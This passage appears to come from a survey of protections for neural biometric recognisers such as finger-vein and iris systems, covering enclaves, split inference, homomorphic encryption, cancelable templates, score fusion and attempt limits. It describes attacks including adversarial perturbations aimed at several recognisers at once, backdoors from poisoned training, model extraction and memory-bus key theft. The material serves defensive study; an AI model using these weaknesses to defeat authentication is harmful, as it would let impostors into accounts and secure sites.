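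These figures apply when the weights are already in memory. Loading and decrypting them from disk for every request made the large networks another 3.8 to 6.2 times slower. To reduce this delay, InferONNX splits the network into consecutive parts that each fit into protected memory, and loads, decrypts and runs one part at a time. EfficientNet V2 ran about four times faster this way than when it was loaded whole, but the time for MobileNet V2, which takes up only 13.5 MB, hardly changed.

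Steiakakis and Vasiliadis ran networks in an enclave using Python, which needs more memory than the low-level languages most such systems use. Small models took about 17% longer to run than without protection. Larger ones took 97% longer, compared with 265% for a system written in Rust, so the choice of software can matter as much as the hardware.

The memory limit has largely disappeared on recent servers. In *MVTEE*, Qin and Gu (2025) used a machine with 128 GB of protected memory, a thousand times the old limit. But Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis note that the newer version of SGX protects only partly against physical attacks.

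### Putting only some layers inside

Graphics processors (GPUs) run neural networks much faster than ordinary processors, but until recently they had no trusted execution environment (TEE) of their own. Many designs therefore run only part of the network in a TEE and the rest on an unprotected GPU or processor.

eNNclave keeps only the last layers secret. The earlier layers come from a public network and stay fixed during retraining, so they contain nothing about the company's employees. This suits vein recognisers that start from a public ImageNet network, but leaving the public layers unchanged reduces accuracy, by 1% to 5.5% on one network according to Shen and colleagues.

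SOTER, Shen and colleagues' own system, disguises weights before it sends them to the GPU. It uses a property of layers that only multiply and add:

output with weights μW = μ × output with weights W

The enclave picks a secret number μ for each operation, multiplies the weights by it, and sends the scaled weights to the GPU. It then divides the GPU's output by μ. For example, if the weights are 0.2 and −0.4 and μ is 5, the GPU receives 1 and −2. For inputs of 3 and 1, the GPU computes 3 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 1, and the enclave divides this by 5 to get the correct answer, 0.2.

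SOTER also checks whether someone has tampered with the GPU's work. The enclave mixes in test inputs whose correct outputs it already knows, and disguises them as ordinary inputs. SOTER detected all 10,000 simulated attacks that altered weights at random, and ten test inputs were enough in 99.9% of cases.

The disguise has a weakness when used on a recogniser, because multiplying all the weights in an operation by the same number, μ, leaves their ratios unchanged, as with 1 and −2 above. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, which a positive μ does not change. By default, about a fifth of the suitable operations stay in the enclave, so the attacker still lacks part of the network. Shen and colleagues tested whether an attacker could copy the model or tamper with it, but not whether the visible weights help to compute adversarial examples.

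*SecDeep* (Liu, Garcia and colleagues, 2021) protects the user's data instead of the weights. It assumes the model may be public, and uses TrustZone to keep the data secret from the moment the sensor digitises it. Only code that handles this data runs in the secure world, which reduces the trusted part of the software from 232,000 lines to about 1,000. SecDeep also detects changes to the model. It would suit a phone that must not leak vein images, but it leaves the attacker with full knowledge of the network.

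Wang and Habib pursue a similar aim in *Protect Data Confidentiality for On-device Machine Learning through Split Inference*. They put the first and last layers of MobileNet V1 in two separate enclaves and leave the middle layers unprotected. An attacker who observes the middle layers sees neither the image nor the final result, and cannot easily reconstruct the image without the first layer's weights. But those weights may not stay secret in practice. Schlögl and Böhme observe that the first layers of a network change little during retraining, so an attacker could guess them from the public network that the developers retrained.

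The protection increased inference time by 71% for the widest of three versions of MobileNet, 133% for the middle one and 430% for the narrowest. Most of the increase came from encrypting the image and sending it to the first enclave, which took about the same time for all three versions. This step alone added 62% to the widest version's unprotected inference time and more than 400% to the narrowest's. The figures were measured on software that imitates a RISC-V processor, so they don't reliably predict the delay on a real device.

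| Design | Runs in the protected area | Keeps weights secret | Detects tampering outside | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eNNclave | Last layers | Last layers only | No | 1% to 5.5% lower accuracy on one network |
| SOTER | Some operations, with the rest disguised outside | Yes, except for ratios | Yes | Up to 27% slower than a similar design without tamper checks |
| SecDeep | Code that handles user data | No | Yes | Three to five times the delay of an unprotected GPU |
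| Split Inference | First and last layers | First and last layers only | No | 71% to 430% more inference time |
| InferONNX | Whole network, one part at a time | Yes | Nothing runs outside | Up to 3.65 times slower, plus loading time |

If nothing checks the layers that run outside the enclave, an attacker who controls the machine can bypass them and send the enclave features computed from a picture of the victim's finger. The enclave would finish the calculation correctly and accept the impostor.

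Tests of these designs used general networks for tasks such as classifying photographs, not vein or iris recognisers. eNNclave mentions face login only as a motivating example, and its experiments used text and pictures of rooms. The measured overheads are still a rough guide, because vein and iris researchers use some of the same networks, including MobileNet, ResNet and DenseNet.

#### What the exposed layers reveal

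Shen and colleagues tested how much the unprotected part of a network helps someone copy it. They trained a substitute for VGG19, an image classifier, using its outputs and any weights they could read outside the enclave. The substitute was least accurate when the whole network was inside the enclave. With AegisDNN, a design that leaves some layers readable, the substitute's accuracy rose sharply as more layers moved outside.

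*No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) questions the security of split networks in general. Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis describe a related system, TEESlice, whose developers argue that splitting a network after training gives weak protection against a well-informed attacker. An attacker who has the public network that the model was built on can use it to fill in much of what the enclave hides. TEESlice therefore sets the split before training, so that sensitive information goes only into weights that will run inside the TEE.

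A vein recogniser is particularly vulnerable to this attack if its developers started from ImageNet weights. If the recogniser is small, putting the whole network in the enclave may be simpler.

### Running several versions and comparing them

A TEE does not fix bugs in the program it protects. Qin and Gu count more than 140 memory errors reported since 2019 in TensorFlow, a widely used neural-network library, some of which could let an attacker run their own code. Hardware faults, such as bit flips, can also change a result inside an enclave.

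The MVTEE system runs several versions of the same network and compares their results at checkpoints. The versions do the same calculation with different software libraries, or with the operations rearranged. For example, one attack flips a bit in the mathematics library OpenBLAS. A version that uses another library would still give the correct result, and the disagreement would raise an alarm. The comparison has to tolerate small differences, because the libraries round numbers differently.

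In a realistic test, Qin and Gu divided each network into five parts and ran three versions of one part. A single image took 19% to 129% longer than without MVTEE, or 64% to 176% longer with three versions of three parts. A server that handles a steady stream of images can work on several at once, one in each part of the network, but a cash machine with one customer cannot. With three versions of one part, the server processed 82% to 209% more images per second than the original network did one at a time.

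MVTEE would not detect a backdoor from poisoned training, because every version of the model has the same learned response to the trigger. An adversarial image would also mislead every version. Unnervik's model pairing is more likely to detect backdoors because it compares separately trained networks. Qin and Gu exclude backdoors and model extraction from their security claims.

### Reading keys from the memory bus

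Most of these designs also assume that the TEE works. eNNclave, SecDeep, SOTER and MVTEE all exclude side-channel attacks from their threat models. Such attacks use indirect signs, such as timing or memory traffic, to work out secrets.

*TEE.fail*, an attack that researchers made public in October 2025, broke this assumption on current servers. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker puts a device called an interposer between the processor and its memory and records the data passing between them. The equipment costs under $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025).

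The recorded data is encrypted, but SC Media reports that the encryption in these Intel and AMD chips is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An observer can therefore see when a value repeats during a cryptographic calculation and use the repetitions to work out the secret key.

The researchers extracted keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines. Some were attestation keys, including keys from fully updated machines. An attacker with such a key can sign a false report that a program is running in an enclave. In the vein example, the supplier would check the signature in step 3, find it valid, and send the weights to the attacker. The stolen keys also let the researchers undermine attestation for Nvidia's protected GPUs, so moving the recogniser to one of them would not solve the problem.

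Two other attacks from the same autumn, WireTap and Battering RAM, also used a device on the memory bus, but on servers with the older DDR4 memory.

SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the weakness that TEE.fail uses. Both companies regard such physical attacks as outside what their products protect against. That position is reasonable for a bank that runs its own locked data centre, although a dishonest technician could still get in. It is less reassuring for a supplier whose secret model runs on a customer's server, because the customer can open the case. The attacks are not direct evidence that a TrustZone chip in a door lock or cash machine has the same weakness, but attackers can physically reach those devices.

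### Computing on encrypted templates

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Its security depends on mathematics rather than on isolation by the processor, so a recording of the memory bus would contain only encrypted templates.

Comparing iris codes suits it well. Let xᵢ be the bits of the new code and tᵢ those of the template. The number of differing bits is

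differing bits = Σxᵢ + Σ(1 − 2xᵢ) · tᵢ

To count the bits that differ between a new code and a template, the server starts with the number of 1s in the new code. It then subtracts each template bit where the new code has a 1 and adds it where the new code has a 0. If the new code is 1001 and the template is 1011, this gives 2 − 1 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 1, so one bit differs. The server can do this with encrypted template bits because it only adds or subtracts them. The result is an encrypted distance, which a separate server with the secret key decrypts and compares with the threshold. The same approach works for the cosine of two embeddings of length 1, because it is a sum of products.

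Encryption does not change the decision for iris codes. Embeddings may lose a little precision because many encryption schemes work with whole numbers.

Running a whole network this way is much harder. Networks typically replace negative numbers with zero between layers, which addition and multiplication alone cannot do exactly, so developers have to approximate this step or redesign the network. Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis describe one fast method that uses a simplified network and loses some accuracy. Schlögl and Böhme consider homomorphic encryption unsuitable for large networks because it requires too much computation and communication. A practical system might therefore compute the embedding normally on the customer's device and encrypt only the comparison. This would protect the template database, but not the weights on the device.

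The key also has to be kept off the server that holds the templates. If one administrator controls both, encryption adds little protection. The system should keep the exact distance secret, as it would any other score.

### Templates that a system can replace

A cancelable template is a version of the original template that has been deliberately distorted using a key. If someone steals it, the system can issue a new one from the same finger with a different key. Under the ISO/IEC 24745 standard, nobody should be able to recover the original sample from the template, or tell whether templates in two databases belong to the same person. The distortion should also do little harm to recognition.

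*CFVNet* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2024) builds key-based scrambling into a finger-vein network. The first layers turn the image into a map of features, and the software locates the most useful region. It then divides the map into blocks and distorts them with an irregular grid. Using the customer's key, it keeps 80% of the blocks and puts them in a new order, repeating some to fill the gaps. The remaining layers recognise the finger from this scrambled map. Because some blocks are missing, knowing the order is not enough to rebuild the original map.

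CFVNet had an average equal error rate of 0.01% across four finger-vein datasets. It scored 0.025 on a measure of how easily someone could link two templates, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

CFVNet's error rate is far lower than Pilarek and colleagues', but they tested fingers that were not in the training data, while CFVNet's last layer has one output for each enrolled finger. Each customer also has a different key, which helps the system tell customers apart regardless of their veins. To measure how much the veins contribute, a tester would have to give every impostor the victim's key.

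To cancel a stolen key, Wang and colleagues advise issuing a new one and retraining the network. Adding a customer would presumably require retraining too, because the last layer has no output for their finger. A bank with a million customers could hardly retrain the network every time. Other cancelable methods avoid retraining by applying the distortion to a finished embedding.

Cancelable templates do not stop an attacker from computing adversarial images. An attacker who has the key and the weights can treat the distortion as another fixed step in the network and compute gradients through it.

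### What each protection stops

A TEE can guarantee that the intended program processed a given image with the intended weights, but not that the program's answer is correct. If a printed finger scores 0.60 against the victim's template and the threshold is 0.50, even a perfect TEE computes 0.60, accepts the impostor and signs the decision. The same happens with a perturbed image of the impostor's own finger. The table assumes that the whole recogniser runs in a TEE, that homomorphic encryption covers only the comparison, and that each customer has a separate key for their cancelable template.

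| Attack | TEE | Homomorphic encryption | Cancelable templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights from the device | Stops it if the hardware holds | No protection | No protection |
| Copying the model through queries | No protection, but can enforce a query limit | No protection | No protection |
| Changing the weights on disk | Detects it | No protection | No protection |
| Flipping a bit in memory | Depends on the hardware; MVTEE can detect some cases | No protection | No protection |
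| Using a backdoor from poisoned training | No protection | No protection | Attacker may also need a key |
| Stealing the template database | Thief gets only sealed data | Thief gets only encrypted data | System can issue new templates |
| Recording the memory bus | Failed on the servers tested | Templates stay encrypted | No protection during recognition |
| Injecting an image after the sensor | Stops it only if the sensor proves its identity | No protection | Attacker also needs the key |
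| Showing a fake finger or eye | Computes the wrong answer correctly | Computes the wrong answer correctly | Attacker also needs the key |
| Submitting a perturbed image | Computes the wrong answer correctly, but hides the weights | Computes the wrong answer correctly | Attacker also needs the key |

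## Safeguards in the final accept-or-reject decision

A recogniser and a fake detector each produce a score, but a cash machine or border gate needs a single answer. Even if neither network changes, the number of attacks that succeed depends on how the system reaches that answer, how often somebody may try, and what happens after a doubtful result.

### Combining the detector and the recogniser

The simplest design applies two thresholds, one after the other. The finger-vein system of Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues applies the detector's threshold first. Reversing the order would not change any decision, because the user has to pass both tests, but it could change how long a refusal takes. If the system stops at the first failed test, an attacker can time the refusal and work out which test the fake failed.

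A system can instead fuse the two scores into one:

fused score = w · match score + (1 − w) · detector's score

Suppose a system gives the match score and the detector's score equal weight (w = 0.5) and sets a threshold of 0.50 for the fused score. A fake with a match score of 0.90 and a detector score of 0.30 gets a fused score of 0.60, so the system accepts it, whereas separate thresholds of 0.50 would stop it. But fusion also has a benefit for honest users. A customer with a cold finger might get a match score of 0.48 and a detector score of 0.95, which fails the separate match threshold but gives a fused score of 0.72. A designer can keep part of this benefit by also setting a minimum for each score.

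### How many fakes the whole system accepts

The IAPAR figures given earlier for finger veins come from tests of the recogniser alone, without a detector for fakes. The current standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), defines IAPAR for a complete verification system as the share of impostor attack presentations, all made with the same kind of fake, that the system accepts.

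The standard keeps the kinds of fake separate because an average can hide a serious weakness. It gives the example of two detectors tested on ten kinds of fake. One detects every fake of nine kinds but none of the tenth, for an average of 90%. The other detects 85% of each kind. The first has the better average, but an attacker who discovers that it misses the tenth kind can get past it every time.

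The error rates of the two components do not determine the IAPAR. For a system with two thresholds,

IAPAR = share of fakes that pass the detector × share of those that also match

The second factor is the recogniser's acceptance rate for fakes that pass the detector, which may differ from its rate for all fakes because those that pass may be unusual. Suppose that half of all fakes match the victim and one in ten passes the detector. If the two results are independent, the IAPAR is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. If every fake that passes also matches, it is 10%. If none of them matches, it is zero.

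All three cases are plausible. A sharp, careful copy is more likely to pass both tests than a smudged one, which raises the IAPAR towards 10%. Changes that mislead the detector can also damage the victim's pattern, which lowers the IAPAR towards zero. In one of NEC's iris experiments, no image that passed the detector also matched the victim.

In an invented example from the biometrics company ID R&D, four of 1,000 fakes pass the detector and three of those four match. The IAPAR is therefore 0.3%, only slightly below the detector's miss rate of 0.4%. Of 10,000 genuine attempts on the same system, the detector refuses 420 and the recogniser refuses another five, so 4.25% fail.

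Like the APCER, the IAPAR is zero for a system that refuses everyone. The 2023 edition of the standard therefore adds a relative rate, RIAPAR, which is the IAPAR plus the false rejection rate at the same threshold. In ID R&D's example, an IAPAR of 0.3% and a false rejection rate of 4.25% give a RIAPAR of 4.55%.

The 2025 fingerprint competition shows why both parts are necessary. Orrù and colleagues asked each team for a detector score and a second score combining it with the match score. The table gives the results at the fixed threshold, with RIAPAR calculated from the other columns.

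| System | Fakes that passed the detector | Fakes the complete system accepted (IAPAR) | Genuine attempts refused | RIAPAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIFESP | 16.41% | 0.22% | 99.69% | 99.91% |
| JIIOV | 27.32% | 16.47% | 19.16% | 35.63% |
| Dermalog | 96.18% | 50.69% | 18.84% | 69.53% |

UNIFESP's system has by far the lowest IAPAR, but it is useless because it refused almost everybody. Its overall accuracy was still 79.92% because four fifths of the comparisons were fakes or strangers. A program that always answered "no" would have scored 80%. Dermalog's detector missed far fewer fakes in another part of the competition, so its poor result here may come from how the company set up the score.

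A complete system can accept more fakes than another even though its detector misses fewer. On one group of fakes, JIIOV's detector missed 6.99% and UNIFESP's missed 8.5%, but JIIOV's complete system accepted 5.00% and UNIFESP's accepted 0.07%.

### Several tries with the same fake

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each try succeeds independently with a probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

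1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the example above, five tries succeed 22.6% of the time if p is 5%, and 41% of the time if p is 10%.

Tries with the same fake are not independent. According to ISO/IEC's standard, fakes of one kind can differ in success rate because their production or the original pattern varies. Suppose that one fake in ten always works and the other nine never do. A test that shows each fake once would give a success rate of 10%. But an attacker with only one of these fakes would still have a 10% chance of success after five tries, not the 41% expected if the tries were independent.

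That helps the defender only if the attacker has just one fake. An attacker with five different fakes again has a 41% chance of success, and can reuse one that works the next day with near certainty. Position and pressure also vary between tries, so real fakes lie somewhere between the two extremes. To measure the danger, testers have to present each fake as many times as the system allows and count the fakes that succeed at least once. The standard permits this because it lets testers count a series of tries as one presentation.

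### Detecting vein fakes by comparing several recognisers

A fake that deceives one recogniser may not deceive another that uses different features. In *Extensive Threat Analysis of Vein Attack Databases and Attack Detection by Fusion*, Schuiki, Linortner and colleagues (2022) tested 14 vein recognisers on the three public collections of finger-vein fakes mentioned earlier. They set each recogniser's threshold at its equal error rate for honest users. The table shows how many fakes five of the recognisers accepted from one version of each collection.

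| Recogniser | Features compared | PLUS | VERA | SCUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum Curvature | Traced vein lines | 89.65% | 93.18% | 86.33% |
| SIFT | Small distinctive patches | 0% | 14.24% | 30.43% |
| SURF | Small distinctive patches | 0% | 0.91% | 4.18% |
| Local binary patterns | Texture | 0.25% | 16.97% | 45.43% |
| Convolutional neural network | Learned embedding | 0.35% | 17.27% | 68.65% |

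The neural network was the most accurate of the 14 recognisers for honest users on SCUT, with an equal error rate of 0.74%, yet it accepted more than two thirds of the fakes. SURF resisted the fakes on VERA but had an equal error rate of 11.39% there, so it would be a poor recogniser by itself, though it can still be useful as a second check.

Schuiki and colleagues therefore combined the recognisers' scores to detect fakes. One of their methods is a weighted sum, in which a recogniser counts for more if it separates genuine fingers from fakes well:

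weight of recogniser j = (1 / EERⱼ) / (1 / EER₁ + … + 1 / EERₙ)

Here EERⱼ is recogniser j's equal error rate at telling genuine fingers from fakes in the training data. Suppose a vein-line recogniser has a rate of 20% and a patch recogniser 5%, so their weights are 0.2 and 0.8. A genuine finger that scores 0.8 on the first and 0.7 on the second gets 0.72, while a fake that scores 0.9 and 0.2 gets 0.34. A plain average would give the fake 0.55.

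They also tried simpler rules, such as taking the lowest score, and trained classifiers, such as a support vector machine. The next table shows the best result for each collection. The last column gives the share of genuine comparisons that the system rejects when it accepts at most 1% of fakes.

| Collection | Recognisers combined | Equal error rate of detection | Genuine refused |
|---|---|---|---|
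| PLUS, four versions | 2 or 3 | 0% | 0% |
| VERA, full images | 9 | 1.14% | 1.82% |
| VERA, cropped images | 13 | 3.18% | 13.18% |
| SCUT, full images | 7 | 0.33% | 0.17% |
| SCUT, cropped images | 9 | 0.76% | 0.67% |

These figures are optimistic because Schuiki and colleagues tried every combination of the 14 recognisers with 42 ways of scaling and fusing the scores, almost 690,000 versions per collection, and picked the best one after seeing the results. VERA has only 220 genuine comparisons, so a version can easily rank first by luck. However, the trained classifiers often gave reasonable results across the combinations, so the method does not depend entirely on a lucky choice.

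A manufacturer would have to choose the combination in advance and test it on new fakes. Running 13 recognisers also takes longer than running one. No fake in this experiment was designed to pass all the recognisers together.

### Several networks, and attacks that fool all of them

Developers can also combine several fake detectors. Kim and colleagues (2022) generated fake finger-vein images with CycleGAN, a program that learns to turn one kind of image into another. They trained two networks, DenseNet-161 and DenseNet-169, to detect the fakes and combined the two scores with a support vector machine. The average of APCER and BPCER was 0.32% on a collection of images from 33 people and 0.23% on VERA.

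On fakes from a newer generator, the two networks had average errors of 1.05% and 1.03% on the first collection when used separately, and the fused version had 0.82%. The gain from fusion is small, and the three figures may not come from exactly the same fakes. Smoothing the generated images with a simple filter raised the errors of the separate networks to 5.74% and 7.31%, apparently because both relied on fine traces left by the generator. The networks are two sizes of the same design, trained on the same images, so they are likely to miss the same fakes.

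The detectors in the 2025 fingerprint competition had less in common. Computed changes helped fake fingerprints get past JIIOV's detector but not the other two, and Dermalog's accepted only 0.03% of the altered fakes. A system that required all three detectors to accept a finger could therefore have accepted at most 0.03% of those fakes. It would also have refused any genuine finger that even one detector refused, up to about 5% of genuine fingers on that sensor. However, the organisers had not tried to fool all three detectors together.

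An attacker who has several models can aim at all of them at once. For K recognisers, the attacker looks for the change δ that maximises the sum of the match scores:

cos( f₁(x + δ), t₁ ) + … + cos( f_K(x + δ), t_K )

where t₁ to t_K are the victim's templates in the different recognisers. The linear example gives an idea of how much this costs. Changing every pixel by one grey level raised a single recogniser's score by 0.20. If a second recogniser has unrelated weights of the same size, the two agree on the best direction for about half the pixels. Changing those pixels raises both scores by 0.10. To lift a stranger from 0.44 to the threshold of 0.50, the attacker now needs changes of 0.6 grey levels instead of 0.3. Adding a third unrelated recogniser makes no further difference in this example, because following the majority at each pixel still raises every score by 0.10.

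Training the members of an ensemble to differ from one another is a successful defence for classifiers, but it does not carry over directly to embeddings. Amada, Kakizaki and colleagues applied it to face networks in *Improving Adversarial Robustness on Face Recognition Systems* and found no gain in robustness. The system became more robust when they then gave all the networks the same set of vectors to represent the people in the training data. The reason may be that classifiers in an ensemble are all trained to output the same labels, whereas each embedding network can represent the same person with a different vector.

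An ensemble is most useful when its members use different evidence. A printed finger may pass two texture networks for the same reason, but it is less likely to also reproduce the pulse and the reflection of skin at several wavelengths.

### Two traits instead of one

A multimodal system checks two or more traits, such as a finger and an iris. This should make it harder to deceive, but only if it requires every trait to match, because the attacker then has to fake them all.

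The bell curves from the first section, centred on 0.70 for genuine comparisons and 0.20 for strangers, show the difference. This example assumes that the finger and iris scores are independent, the threshold is 0.45, and there is no fake detector. The attacker presents their own eye and a fake finger that matches as well as the real one.

| Rule | Ordinary strangers accepted | Genuine users refused | Attackers with one fake accepted |
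|---|---|---|---|
| Finger only | 0.62% | 0.62% | 99.38% |
| Either trait is enough | 1.24% | 0.004% | 99.38% |
| Average of the two scores | 0.02% | 0.02% | 50% |
| Both traits have to match | 0.004% | 1.24% | 0.62% |

Averaging the finger and iris scores lets in half of the attackers who fake a single trait, because the high finger score makes up for the low iris score. An ordinary test doesn't reveal this weakness, and both error rates there are 30 times lower than for the finger alone. Raising the threshold to 0.57 would cut the attackers' success rate to about 4.5%, but the system would then refuse 3.3% of genuine users. Requiring both traits to match is safer and refuses fewer genuine users here, about one in 80.

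An ordinary test can't reveal this weakness, since its impostors present their own finger and eye. A tester has to try fakes of each trait separately as well as together, and do the same with computed changes. Lee, Yoon and Choi built a system that fuses fingerprint, palmprint and iris, and attacked either one trait or several with FGSM. They found the system vulnerable, but they allowed changes of up to 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 128 grey levels, which would be easy to see.

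Even a rule that requires both traits adds little if an attacker can defeat both in one step. An attacker who can inject images behind the sensors may be able to inject two as easily as one, and stealing a second pattern may not be difficult either. Schuiki and colleagues recall that in 2018 German hackers deceived a commercial hand-vein reader in front of a conference audience, using a pattern they had captured from a few metres away.

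### Limiting attempts and information

A limit on failed attempts works best against attacks in which the attacker learns from the system's responses. At three tries a day, the 10,000-query attack that took 14 hours in the earlier example would take about nine years. The limit doesn't help if an image prepared on a surrogate works the first time, or if the attacker owns an identical device to practise on.

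The terminal also needs its own limit on attempts, because a limit per account does not stop someone who tries a master vein once on each of many accounts. A limit on template updates would catch the gradual attack on stored templates, which a counter of failures would miss because the system accepts each altered image that moves the template.

If failures are independent and the false rejection rate is 2.28%, a limit of three tries would lock out only about one honest user in 84,000. But a cut or a cold finger can spoil all three tries, so lockouts will be more common than this and will affect the same people repeatedly. Anyone who knows a customer's account name may also be able to lock them out on purpose.

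Hiding the scores removes an attacker's easiest way to improve an image step by step. The system should also give the same message, after the same delay, whether the detector or the recogniser refused. These measures slow a query attack but don't end it, because HopSkipJump needs only the final decision. Honest users also lose feedback, since they can't tell whether to clean the finger or move it. General advice about positioning, based only on the finger's outline, would restore some of that feedback without revealing a score.

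### Stricter thresholds

A stricter threshold can stop mediocre fakes while rejecting few additional genuine users. In Schuiki and colleagues' tests on the back of the hand, one recogniser's scores for genuine users and strangers did not overlap, so any threshold in the gap between them gave an equal error rate of zero. But with fakes shown moving on a phone screen, the recogniser accepted 93.15% at the lenient end of the gap and none at the strict end. Developers who test without fakes would have no reason to prefer either end.

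A real system would refuse some genuine users. Each hand's images came from a single video, so they resembled one another much more than scans from different days would. In the bell-curve example, a threshold of 0.57 refuses almost one genuine user in ten.

A good copy scores about as high as a real finger, so no threshold can separate them. An attacker who has the model's weights can also get past a raised threshold by running PGD for a few more steps, as long as the budget allows.

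### Referring doubtful cases to a person

A system can use two thresholds instead of one, accepting scores above the upper threshold, refusing those below the lower one and abstaining in between. Suppose it accepts above 0.57, refuses below 0.45 and refers everyone else to a member of staff. It would then accept 90.3% of genuine users at once, refuse 0.6% and refer 9.1%, while about 0.01% of strangers would get in without a staff check. For 10,000 genuine visits, staff would handle about 900 referrals, which may suit a border crossing but not an unattended cash machine.

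Staff should look at the actual finger or eye, or check a passport, rather than judge the infrared image. People did badly at judging such images in the 2023 iris competition, and the other checks do not depend on the attacker's image.

Review is also sensible when recognisers disagree. If a vein-line recogniser finds a strong match and a patch recogniser finds none, the cause may be a fake or a poor scan. Referring the case delays an honest user by a few minutes instead of refusing them, so the operator can use a more sensitive alarm. But an attack that makes every score high is never sent to the reviewer, because the recognisers agree.

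### Adding a second factor

Requiring a card, phone or PIN as well as a biometric protects against failures of the whole biometric system, including those caused by master veins and many backdoors. If a fake has a 5% chance of success on each of three independent tries, it has a 14.3% chance of succeeding at least once. If the attacker must also guess a random four-digit PIN in three tries, the chance of passing both checks falls to about one in 23,000, but it stays at 14.3% if the attacker has watched the customer type the PIN.

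A system that combines a finger scan with a PIN has to require both. Many systems accept the PIN alone when the scan fails, so that an injured customer can still get in. An attacker can then skip the finger scan and attack only the PIN. A safer fallback requires a second check besides the PIN, such as a registered phone or a visit to a branch, but it takes the customer longer.

A second factor doesn't stop an accomplice who enrolled with a trigger or a morphed iris, because the accomplice can hand over the card and PIN as well. It also doesn't prevent evasion, because a traveller on a watch list wants the system to find no match and will not volunteer a second proof of identity.
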